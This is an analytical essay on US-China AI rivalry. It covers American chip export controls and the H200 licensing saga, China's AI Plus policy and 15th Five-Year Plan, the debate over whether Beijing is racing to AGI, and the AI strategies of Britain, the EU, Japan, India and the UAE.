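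The rivalry with China is real, even if some people profit from it, as arms makers did from the Cold War. The Cipher Brief article, which argues against the race account, still says that the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, and that China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, had good reason to warn that the Chinese Communist Party has made AI a national priority.

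These facts show that the United States and China compete in industry and armed force, as they did before language models existed. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is true only if there is also a finishing line and the first to cross it stays ahead for good. The evidence about Chinese robots and staff officers doesn't establish that, and Rendall and his co-authors, who take superintelligence seriously, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it. The claim about a finishing line has the least evidence behind it and provides the strongest excuse for haste, so the motives of the people who spread the account matter most here.

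## Chip exports to China: whether to sell or to deny

Only a few companies can design the chips that frontier models run on, and the largest seller is Nvidia, an American company. Officials who see AI mainly as a product should let Nvidia sell to China, since every sale earns money and keeps a customer away from Chinese chipmakers, while those who see it as strategic power should block the sales and accept the lost revenue. Few other decisions separate the two views so sharply, and the US government has changed its policy several times since 2022.

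### As large a lead as possible

Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, made the case for denial in a speech in September 2022. The United States had long used a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in sensitive technology. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal made anything that slowed China down a gain, whereas under the old approach Chinese progress did no harm as long as America progressed too.

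The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the controls on 7 October 2022, saying it wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military modernisation and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length of those operations in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia slowed down only the data links and sold the result in China as the A800.

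BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the second test. Chips now needed a licence if they scored at least 4,800 in "total processing performance" (TPP), or at least 1,600 if they packed that performance into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs models well but is weak for training them.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a wider gap in the 2023 rule. BIS barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that covered renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, and both countries became leading importers of the chips. Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report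 cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

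### From the H20 to the H200

A month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to export even the H20, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July 2025 the administration relented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and said America should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to its technology while keeping back its best chips. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. This was an odd safeguard, since it did not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army.

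Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said after meeting Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 16,000 TPP, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the score of the H20, which his officials had restricted eight months earlier.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, under which it reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of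 BIS, gave a commercial reason for controlled sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Nvidia's general counsel told a House committee that Commerce had shared its draft conditions with Nvidia, which then collected edits from the buyers Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the committee's summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department said it had long discussed conditions with applicants.

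On 14 July 2026 Kessler testified to Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Few chips had been delivered, but Kessler's bureau had been generous with licences. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved the sale of about 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to take the chips.

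### Autumn 2026

Deliveries picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them.

US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, BIS released a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil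 also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days from that date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule's sections mix the two views of AI. Closing the rental route makes sense if computing power is dangerous in a rival's hands, wherever the machines are. But BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos and products for users, so ByteDance can keep renting chips for what officials regard as ordinary business. BIS also formally repealed the control on model weights, which an official worried about a rival obtaining a finished model would have wanted to strengthen. In its announcement, BIS (2026) promised both to promote American technology around the world and to stop others from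 exploiting it against national security.

The same announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own press release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign of a split inside the government. Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained days before about Commerce's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. But by 20 November he was saying older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

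In early December 2026, American companies may still apply to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington has never allowed sales of the next generation, Blackwell, although Nvidia asked for them. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow them in two or three years, when Blackwell is no longer the most advanced. He has in effect gone back to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected.

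### The argument for each side

Nvidia has argued for years that export curbs give the Chinese market to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main alternative to its chips. The argument is plainly self-interested, but it has some merit. AI software is written for a particular family of chips and is expensive to move to another, so a Chinese industry that runs on Nvidia's chips stays dependent on an American supplier. Revenue from China also helps pay for research into the next generation of chips. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can improve its products before selling them abroad.

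The revenue argument is weak at present. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre sales next year, but Kress replied that the rule would not change total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it earns little more by selling a chip to China than by selling it to another buyer.

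Anthropic has argued for denial more strongly than any other large AI company. In an essay of January 2025, Amodei wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips, and that if China didn't get them, America and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful models, at least for a time. In January 2026 he compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who sell or give away cheaper models, and it needs enormous numbers of chips, so the controls would hamper its competitors and leave more chips for itself. They would also reduce revenue for Nvidia, which agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

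The case for denial rests on how few good chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In the six months to May 2026, his bureau approved licences for more than four times that number. Conditions on who may use exported chips are also hard to enforce. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on an American blacklist.

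Opponents of denial doubt that this computing power would be decisive. The Cipher Brief article argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which a country gains a lasting advantage. It also argues that even if the controls have slowed the training of Chinese frontier models, they have not reduced China's lead in putting AI to use.

The right choice also depends on how soon officials expect AI to become decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China makes one unit of computing power in the first year. If America refuses to sell, Chinese output doubles every year because Chinese customers have to buy at home. If America sells three units a year, Chinese output grows by only 50% a year. After three years, China has accumulated about 14 units with American sales and 7 without, but after five years it has about 28 with sales and 31 without. Someone who expects superintelligence within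 three years should therefore refuse to sell, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades might sell to preserve American power. So a decision to sell doesn't prove that officials see AI as just a product.

The calculation depends on American sales slowing China's own chip industry. If Beijing makes its companies buy Chinese chips anyway, domestic output grows just as fast whether or not America sells, and the imports add to China's total supply. Lutnick hoped that developers would become addicted to American chips, which required Chinese officials not to intervene, but he gave them warning by announcing it on television.

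### What Beijing did with the offer

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. It set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014, and American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 showed Chinese officials how much damage Washington could do by cutting off components. The 2022 controls made that aim more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers customers who had previously preferred Nvidia. These effects don't show whether the controls also persuaded Xi that AI is a decisive weapon.

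If China's leaders believed this and expected the decision soon, they would buy every American chip they could before Washington changed its policy again. Instead, Beijing has discouraged or limited purchases. In July 2025, weeks after Trump allowed H20 sales to resume, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip had security flaws. In September it told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. When the H200 became available in 2026, Beijing issued import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

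By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That is 800 times the number of chips at which Washington now thinks a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power.

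If Chinese leaders believed that a few months' lead would settle the contest, they would probably not let chips sit idle in a warehouse. More likely, they regard the chip industry itself as the strategic asset and will accept slower progress in AI for some years in order to build it. They could hold this view for economic or military reasons. The evidence does not show that they are indifferent to AI, since the rule that keeps H200s off the mainland still lets Chinese companies use them in data centres abroad. Beijing seems to have wanted the computing power without becoming reliant on imports.

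The November rule restricts that compromise. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". If the rule holds, Chinese companies will have to buy more from Huawei, which may serve the older aim better than any order from Beijing could.

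### Strategy or bargaining

The US government restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, permitted sales of a far stronger chip in December, and closed off access through rental eleven months later. No steady belief about the power of AI would have led to these decisions. A government racing China for superintelligence would not have approved 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, but the US also withheld its Blackwell chips, which it would have sold if it saw AI only as a product.

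Trade bargaining explains the timing of the concessions much better. The US allowed H20 sales again alongside a deal on magnets, and allowed H200 sales after a meeting with Xi. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". He pointed out that Commerce had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Commerce had held back more than 100 names from the list, including the AI company DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Trump was about to fly to Shenzhen when he was asked about the split among his officials, on the day the rental rule came out. He said that nobody would want to "insult China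 just before you get there", as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports.

Lobbying is also part of the explanation. Huang spent months pressing for the H200 decision, and Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a donation that came up in Huang's testimony to the House, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the affair "a huge corruption scandal". Nobody has shown that the gift bought the policy, and Trump may simply have found Huang's argument about Huawei convincing.

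Neither explanation fits the rental rule well. Officials released it three days before the summit, with nothing visible in return, and it threatened sales at Nvidia, whose founder Trump liked. It looks more like the work of people in the Treasury and the National Security Council who want to deny China computing power, and who got their chance when the Megaspeed affair embarrassed their opponents. They have plenty of support in Congress. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, told Huang that the race was "not simply about market share" but about American sovereignty and dominance (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia had already made concessions on 30 November, when it promised to apply the new rule worldwide and said that it trusted Congress and the administration to set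 "appropriate limits" on sales to countries such as China.

The next few months should help show whether Trump wants to deny China computing power or bargain with it. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the deadline for foreign data centres falls five weeks later. If Trump relaxes the rule in exchange for minerals or soybean purchases, it was another bargaining tool. If he enforces it while Beijing cuts off rare earths, he will have accepted a real loss for the first time to keep computing power out of Chinese hands.

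## China: AI for the economy, and how far it is also racing

Beijing's published plans for AI help explain its reluctance to let in American chips. Since 2017 officials have given ministries, provinces and companies instructions on AI, mostly about using it in factories, hospitals, farms and government offices. The plans also cover the armed forces. In March 2026 planners added a short phrase that some translators render as AGI, though the Chinese words may mean something more modest.

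### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AI then mostly meant systems built for one task, so the goal was less of a race for transformative AI than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate staged in April 2025 between an invented "Believer" and "Skeptic", lists Beijing's priorities at the time as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The much-advertised "AI megaproject" cost only about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. The plan also called for civilian institutes and the armed forces to share their work on AI. It used the Chinese term for AGI once, in passing, for a line of mathematical research, according to the newsletter High Capacity.

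In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change. High Capacity notes that he did not mention AGI. He also talked about monitoring risks, warning of them early and preparing for emergencies.

The State Council issued detailed instructions four months later in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus". Companies are to use AI in design, production and services, and farmers are to use it for breeding crops and running machinery. Scientists are to build large models and shared datasets for research. Officials are to use AI in city management, public tenders and policing the internet. The document doesn't mention AGI or the armed forces, although the State Council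 wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security".

The State Council's targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define the rate, and its smart devices include phones and cars, so China might get a long way towards 90% just by people replacing their phones. China could meet these targets without ever having the best model in the world. The policy closely fits Jeffrey Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention.

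### Thirty mentions of AI

The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Five-year plans guide budgets and officials' careers, so a priority in one carries more weight than a priority in a speech. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that this is the first plan since chatbots became popular and Washington restricted chip exports. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI and finds that the emphasis has shifted from frontier research, in the plan for 2021–25, to deployment. Many phrases in the new plan come almost word for word from AI Plus.

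The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, calls for industry to use AI at every stage from design to operation, and to use it in running power grids and forecasting wind and solar output. Researchers are to work on high-performance chips, basic software and ways of interpreting what models do. Government offices should adopt language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". The plan also calls for cheaper computing for small companies and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters would be useful for training frontier models, but a feasibility study falls short of a Manhattan Project for AI.

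Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" and reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes Beijing as surprisingly subdued about an industry that had produced seven of the world's 28 strongest language models. Both can be right, because the extraordinary measures also cover quantum technology and other fields. AI is a high priority among many. It comes first of eight items in the planners' list of frontier science, ahead of nuclear fusion and polar exploration. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritising broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

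### What "general AI" means

In the passage on algorithms, planners encourage work on agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. (The passing reference of 2017 presumably did not count as consequential.)

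The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the American sense, or just general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The Politburo used it in the spring of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, in stressing the development of this kind of AI. Party newspapers often explain such announcements, and an article in the *People's Daily* did so a couple of months later. According to ChinaTalk, the writer contrasted AI for one task with AI for several, said the second kind was at an early stage, and did not describe machines that outthink people. The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

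The phrase "exploring pathways" in the five-year plan is weak evidence of a race. It suggests neither a date nor confidence in one method, as AI Safety in China observes. The drafters also call for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research, so they seem to be keeping several routes open. An American laboratory that expected superintelligence within three years from bigger language models would not spread its effort across several methods.

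Some officially approved voices, however, come close to the strategic-power view. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But his laboratory would benefit from a larger national effort, and the five-year plan used much milder language a year later.

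### Too few workers and too few jobs

Automation could ease one of China's labour problems and worsen another. The population is ageing, so fewer workers will have to support more pensioners. If the workforce shrank by 1% a year, it would be nearly 10% smaller after a decade, and each remaining worker would have to produce about 11% more to keep total output level. Yet China's planners also admit, in their opening chapter, to "considerable pressure" on employment and incomes and to weak demand. A robot that fills a vacancy on a production line helps with the first problem, but one that replaces someone who can't find other work makes the second worse.

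Officials try to avoid this by directing machines to work that people can't or shouldn't do. In AI Plus, the State Council called for AI agents in dangerous settings and in jobs with labour shortages, and the five-year plan calls for the same use of robots. The government's AI policy for the energy sector, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions*, includes using AI to replace people in dangerous or labour-intensive tasks in coal mines and on offshore drilling platforms. In manufacturing, officials intend to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Officials also plan for older people to have AI companions and smart assistive devices, which would reduce the demand for carers.

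Much of this depends on robots that don't yet work well enough. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warns that Beijing's embrace of AI doesn't guarantee success and involves a lot of hype. China does start from a strong position. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, it leads in AI for physical machines, while the United States leads in larger models and software agents.

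Officials have become more concerned about unemployment as their ambitions for AI have grown. In 2025 the State Council told officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to direct innovation towards fields that create jobs. Early in 2026 the government said it was preparing a policy document on AI and employment. In the five-year plan, it promises to judge major policies by their effect on jobs, to pay training subsidies directly to companies and trainees, and to improve the arrangements for preventing "large-scale unemployment". It is also counting on AI to create jobs. These are mostly intentions so far, and they resemble the training schemes and studies that followed JD Vance's promise to American workers, although Chinese planners acknowledge more openly that mass unemployment is possible.

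The planners don't seem to expect anything like the end of paid work. They intend to keep raising the retirement age and to find more jobs for the elderly. Pension costs are reason enough for that, but a government that thought machines would soon do most work would have less need to keep people in their sixties working. The official view is a moderate form of the labour-automation view. AI is supposed to make a smaller workforce productive enough to support an older population, over ten years or more.

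### An "intelligentised" army

AI Plus leaves out the armed forces, which have their own part of the five-year plan. Chinese military planners describe modernisation as three overlapping processes. Mechanisation gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatisation links them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to the weapons and to the staff work of deciding how to use them. The defence publisher Janes considers the move to "intelligentised" warfare a priority of the five-year plan, with an emphasis on unmanned and autonomous systems.

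In EUCLERA's translation, planners promise to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent combat forces and ways to counter an enemy's. They also want the PLA to make more use of its data and to have a better channel for adopting civilian technology. That channel makes economic AI policy harder to separate from military AI policy. A company that learns to coordinate warehouse robots under AI Plus also learns something useful for coordinating drones, and the PLA hopes to benefit without having paid for the research.

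None of this requires superintelligence. A drone needs software that can recognise a target when an enemy is jamming its radio link, and a headquarters needs software that sorts reports faster than its staff can. A government could spend heavily on AI of this kind while considering the dominance doctrine unrealistic.

The rest of the military chapter reads like planning for a long contest with familiar weapons. Planners want stronger strategic deterrence, including nuclear forces, for the sake of "global strategic balance and stability". They also want to upgrade conventional units, and they repeat an old rule about building the armed forces with thrift. A planner who expected superintelligence to make submarines and missiles obsolete by 2030 would have doubts about spending on them, but might still buy them in case the forecast was wrong. The plan gives no sums and few specific systems,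 so it is better evidence of what the leadership wants from the PLA than of what the PLA is buying. In November 2026 Xi also agreed with Trump that military decisions about AI should stay in human hands. That fits an army that sees AI as equipment, but it was an easy statement for both leaders to make.

### Is the state racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote *When the chips are down*, gives the firmest answer on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He made a similar case in a press article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

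How Chinese officials behave is better evidence of whether the race story is true than who tells it. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also say that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They think it might start if the race story takes hold, so American talk of a race could eventually cause one.

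The heads of Chinese AI companies state far more ambitious goals than their government does, as statements collected by ChinaTalk show. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and the head of MiniMax compared the road to AGI with the Long March. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, wants to lead the world and talks openly about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also cite, as a contrary sign, an October 2025 NBC News report with the headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

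Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gives a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He expects it to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Since wages make up half of the world's economic output, he says, AGI would create the world's largest industry. This is a stronger version of the labour-automation view than anything in the five-year plan, and it has nothing to do with disarming America. A Chinese company can therefore race for AGI without the state doing so, and without sharing the strategic-power view.

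Not every company agrees. Robin Li of Baidu says that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. The term "AGI" is also often just advertising. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a bar that borrowed it, and finds that Chinese hobbyists associate it with the glamour of Western technology and a wish for quick money.

State funding is the Believer's strongest argument in ChinaTalk's debate. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support for AI over five years. Its chairman called large AI models a "strategic pillar" of national security. The third round of the state's chip investment fund added $47 billion. The bank's programme alone averages $28 billion a year, more than eight times what the US government spends on non-defence AI research. By this measure, China's government looks much more committed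 than America's.

The Skeptic points to where the money goes. The bank is to finance chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. It will use loans, bonds and insurance as well as buying shares, and state banks want to be repaid. A laboratory that may need ten years and tens of billions of dollars to reach AGI, or may never reach it, is a poor borrower. The chip fund is consistent with a race to AGI, but equally with China's older wish to stop depending on American suppliers.

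The company founders also don't act as if they have the whole state behind them. In *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a discussion published by Geopolitechs, Tang Jie asked the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and give small firms a fairer chance against big ones. Liang of DeepSeek met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of his company's success in early 2025. But hardware firms such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the government's work report that spring promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers.

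In early 2025, ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger argument, having found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, but its editors warned that this conclusion might not last. The five-year plan has since strengthened the Skeptic's case about the government, though it has perhaps weakened it slightly on one point, because a national plan now mentions AGI, or something that translates as AGI.

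### Disbelief or a shortage of chips

There are two possible explanations for why China has no giant project to build superintelligence. Officials may not believe that superintelligence is near, or they may believe it but lack the chips. The difference matters a great deal to Washington because it determines what chip controls achieve. If officials don't believe superintelligence is near, the controls deny China chips that its government wasn't going to use to race for it. If they do believe it but lack the chips, the controls are the only thing preventing such a race.

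ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites the way China uses its chips as evidence that Beijing doesn't believe in transformative AI. By one estimate, the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024. A tenth of those would have been enough for a cluster of 100,000, the size that American companies were then building. Instead, companies and local governments spread them across small clusters, many of which were underused. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a million chips of different makes and quality are hard to combine into one machine, and few Chinese teams had the skills to run a large cluster. The hundreds of thousands of H200s held up in Hong Kong in 2026 are stronger evidence, since those were good chips of a single type and the obstacle was Beijing's own import policy.

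The most useful evidence on whether China is racing comes from policy choices that don't depend on chips. A government that believed in a short race could exempt its best laboratories from paperwork, but Chinese officials have done the reverse. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months while regulators finished their rules and granted a licence. Three years later, the five-year planners promised to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. ChinaTalk's Believer calls this diplomatic rhetoric, and it may be, but regulators did delay ERNIE's release for months.

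Officials could also tell companies to stop releasing their models for anyone to download, and they would if they thought a lead of a few months was decisive. Instead, both AI Plus and the five-year plan back open-source AI, and Premier Li boasted of Chinese open models in his 2026 work report, according to AI Safety in China. This evidence is weaker than it looks while China is behind, because a follower gives away little that the leader lacks, and free models win users abroad. It would be much stronger if a Chinese company took the lead and the government still allowed it to publish its models.

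Fear of AI is harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that prominent Chinese thinkers worry about extinction, which makes sense only if they take very powerful AI seriously. At the meetings of March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company, warned that AI might escape human control, and the industry minister said it must remain under human control. So at least some people close to power find superintelligence plausible. But people who fear losing control of it have a reason to slow down. The planners name only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as specific dangers, and a cabinet that expected superintelligence by 2030 would surely have listed a danger from superintelligence as well.

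A secret programme would escape most of these tests. China could hide a laboratory's budget and purpose, and perhaps a medium-sized cluster, but it would have more trouble hiding the people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that America was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. China has a limited number of people who can build frontier models, and the model builders in the Geopolitechs discussion complained that few of them will bet on entirely new approaches. If the best-known names left their companies, or stopped publishing and travelling, foreigners would notice within months. A smaller secret effort is still possible, but it would have to catch up with American companies while having fewer chips and less well-known people than DeepSeek.

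The Chinese government's disbelief in a short race therefore explains more of its behaviour than the shortage of chips does, though the shortage limits what Chinese companies can attempt. The official language has not clearly changed since the middle of 2026. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still found no open Chinese bid for superintelligence. ChinaTalk's editors suggested watching for a radical centralisation of resources together with a new tone in public statements. The obvious place to look first is the feasibility studies for very large clusters. If they lead to cheap computing for thousands of small companies, as the planners say they want, that would support the economic reading, whereas one enormous cluster reserved for a single laboratory would be very hard to reconcile with it.

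## Governments without frontier AI companies

Hardly any government besides those of the United States and China could attempt a race for superintelligence, even if it wanted one. The two countries host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 leading AI models while all other countries released 13, according to *Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. Most other governments talk about AI as a source of growth and better public services. They may believe that this is what AI is for, or they may see little point in discussing a race they can't enter.

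### Growth, workers and electricity

Britain published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, mostly about growth, data centres and public services. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, the AI Security Institute. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of the "incredible potential of technology" and warned that AI would multiply the threat from disinformation and cyberattacks (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that he also listed healthcare, growth, education and defence among AI's uses, admitted that it would disrupt jobs, and said people must heed insiders' warnings about a risk to humanity's existence. His views, like Dario Amodei's, fit all three doctrines.

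The European Union worries about its competitiveness and its dependence on foreign technology. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 aims to reduce that dependence and to spread the use of AI in European industry and public offices. But Chatham House, a London research institute, points out in a study of what middle powers can do that most member states still depend on American companies for cloud services and frontier models. It expects the EU to gain some autonomy by pooling resources, but never to lead at the frontier.

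Japan's workforce is shrinking, so its officials can welcome automation with less fear of unemployment than Chinese officials can. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 presents AI as a way to make offices and businesses much more efficient, though lawmakers also called AI important for national security. In India, by contrast, millions of young people start looking for work each year, and language models can do part of the work its outsourcing companies sell. In October 2025 the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, said AI could create up to four million jobs in five years, but warned that the technology sector would shrink if India did too little.

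The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but few people, and treats computing capacity as a source of influence. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. Chatham House describes the bargain as the UAE giving up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American models. The UAE depends on American technology, but its investments extend American reach, so it could bargain for good terms.

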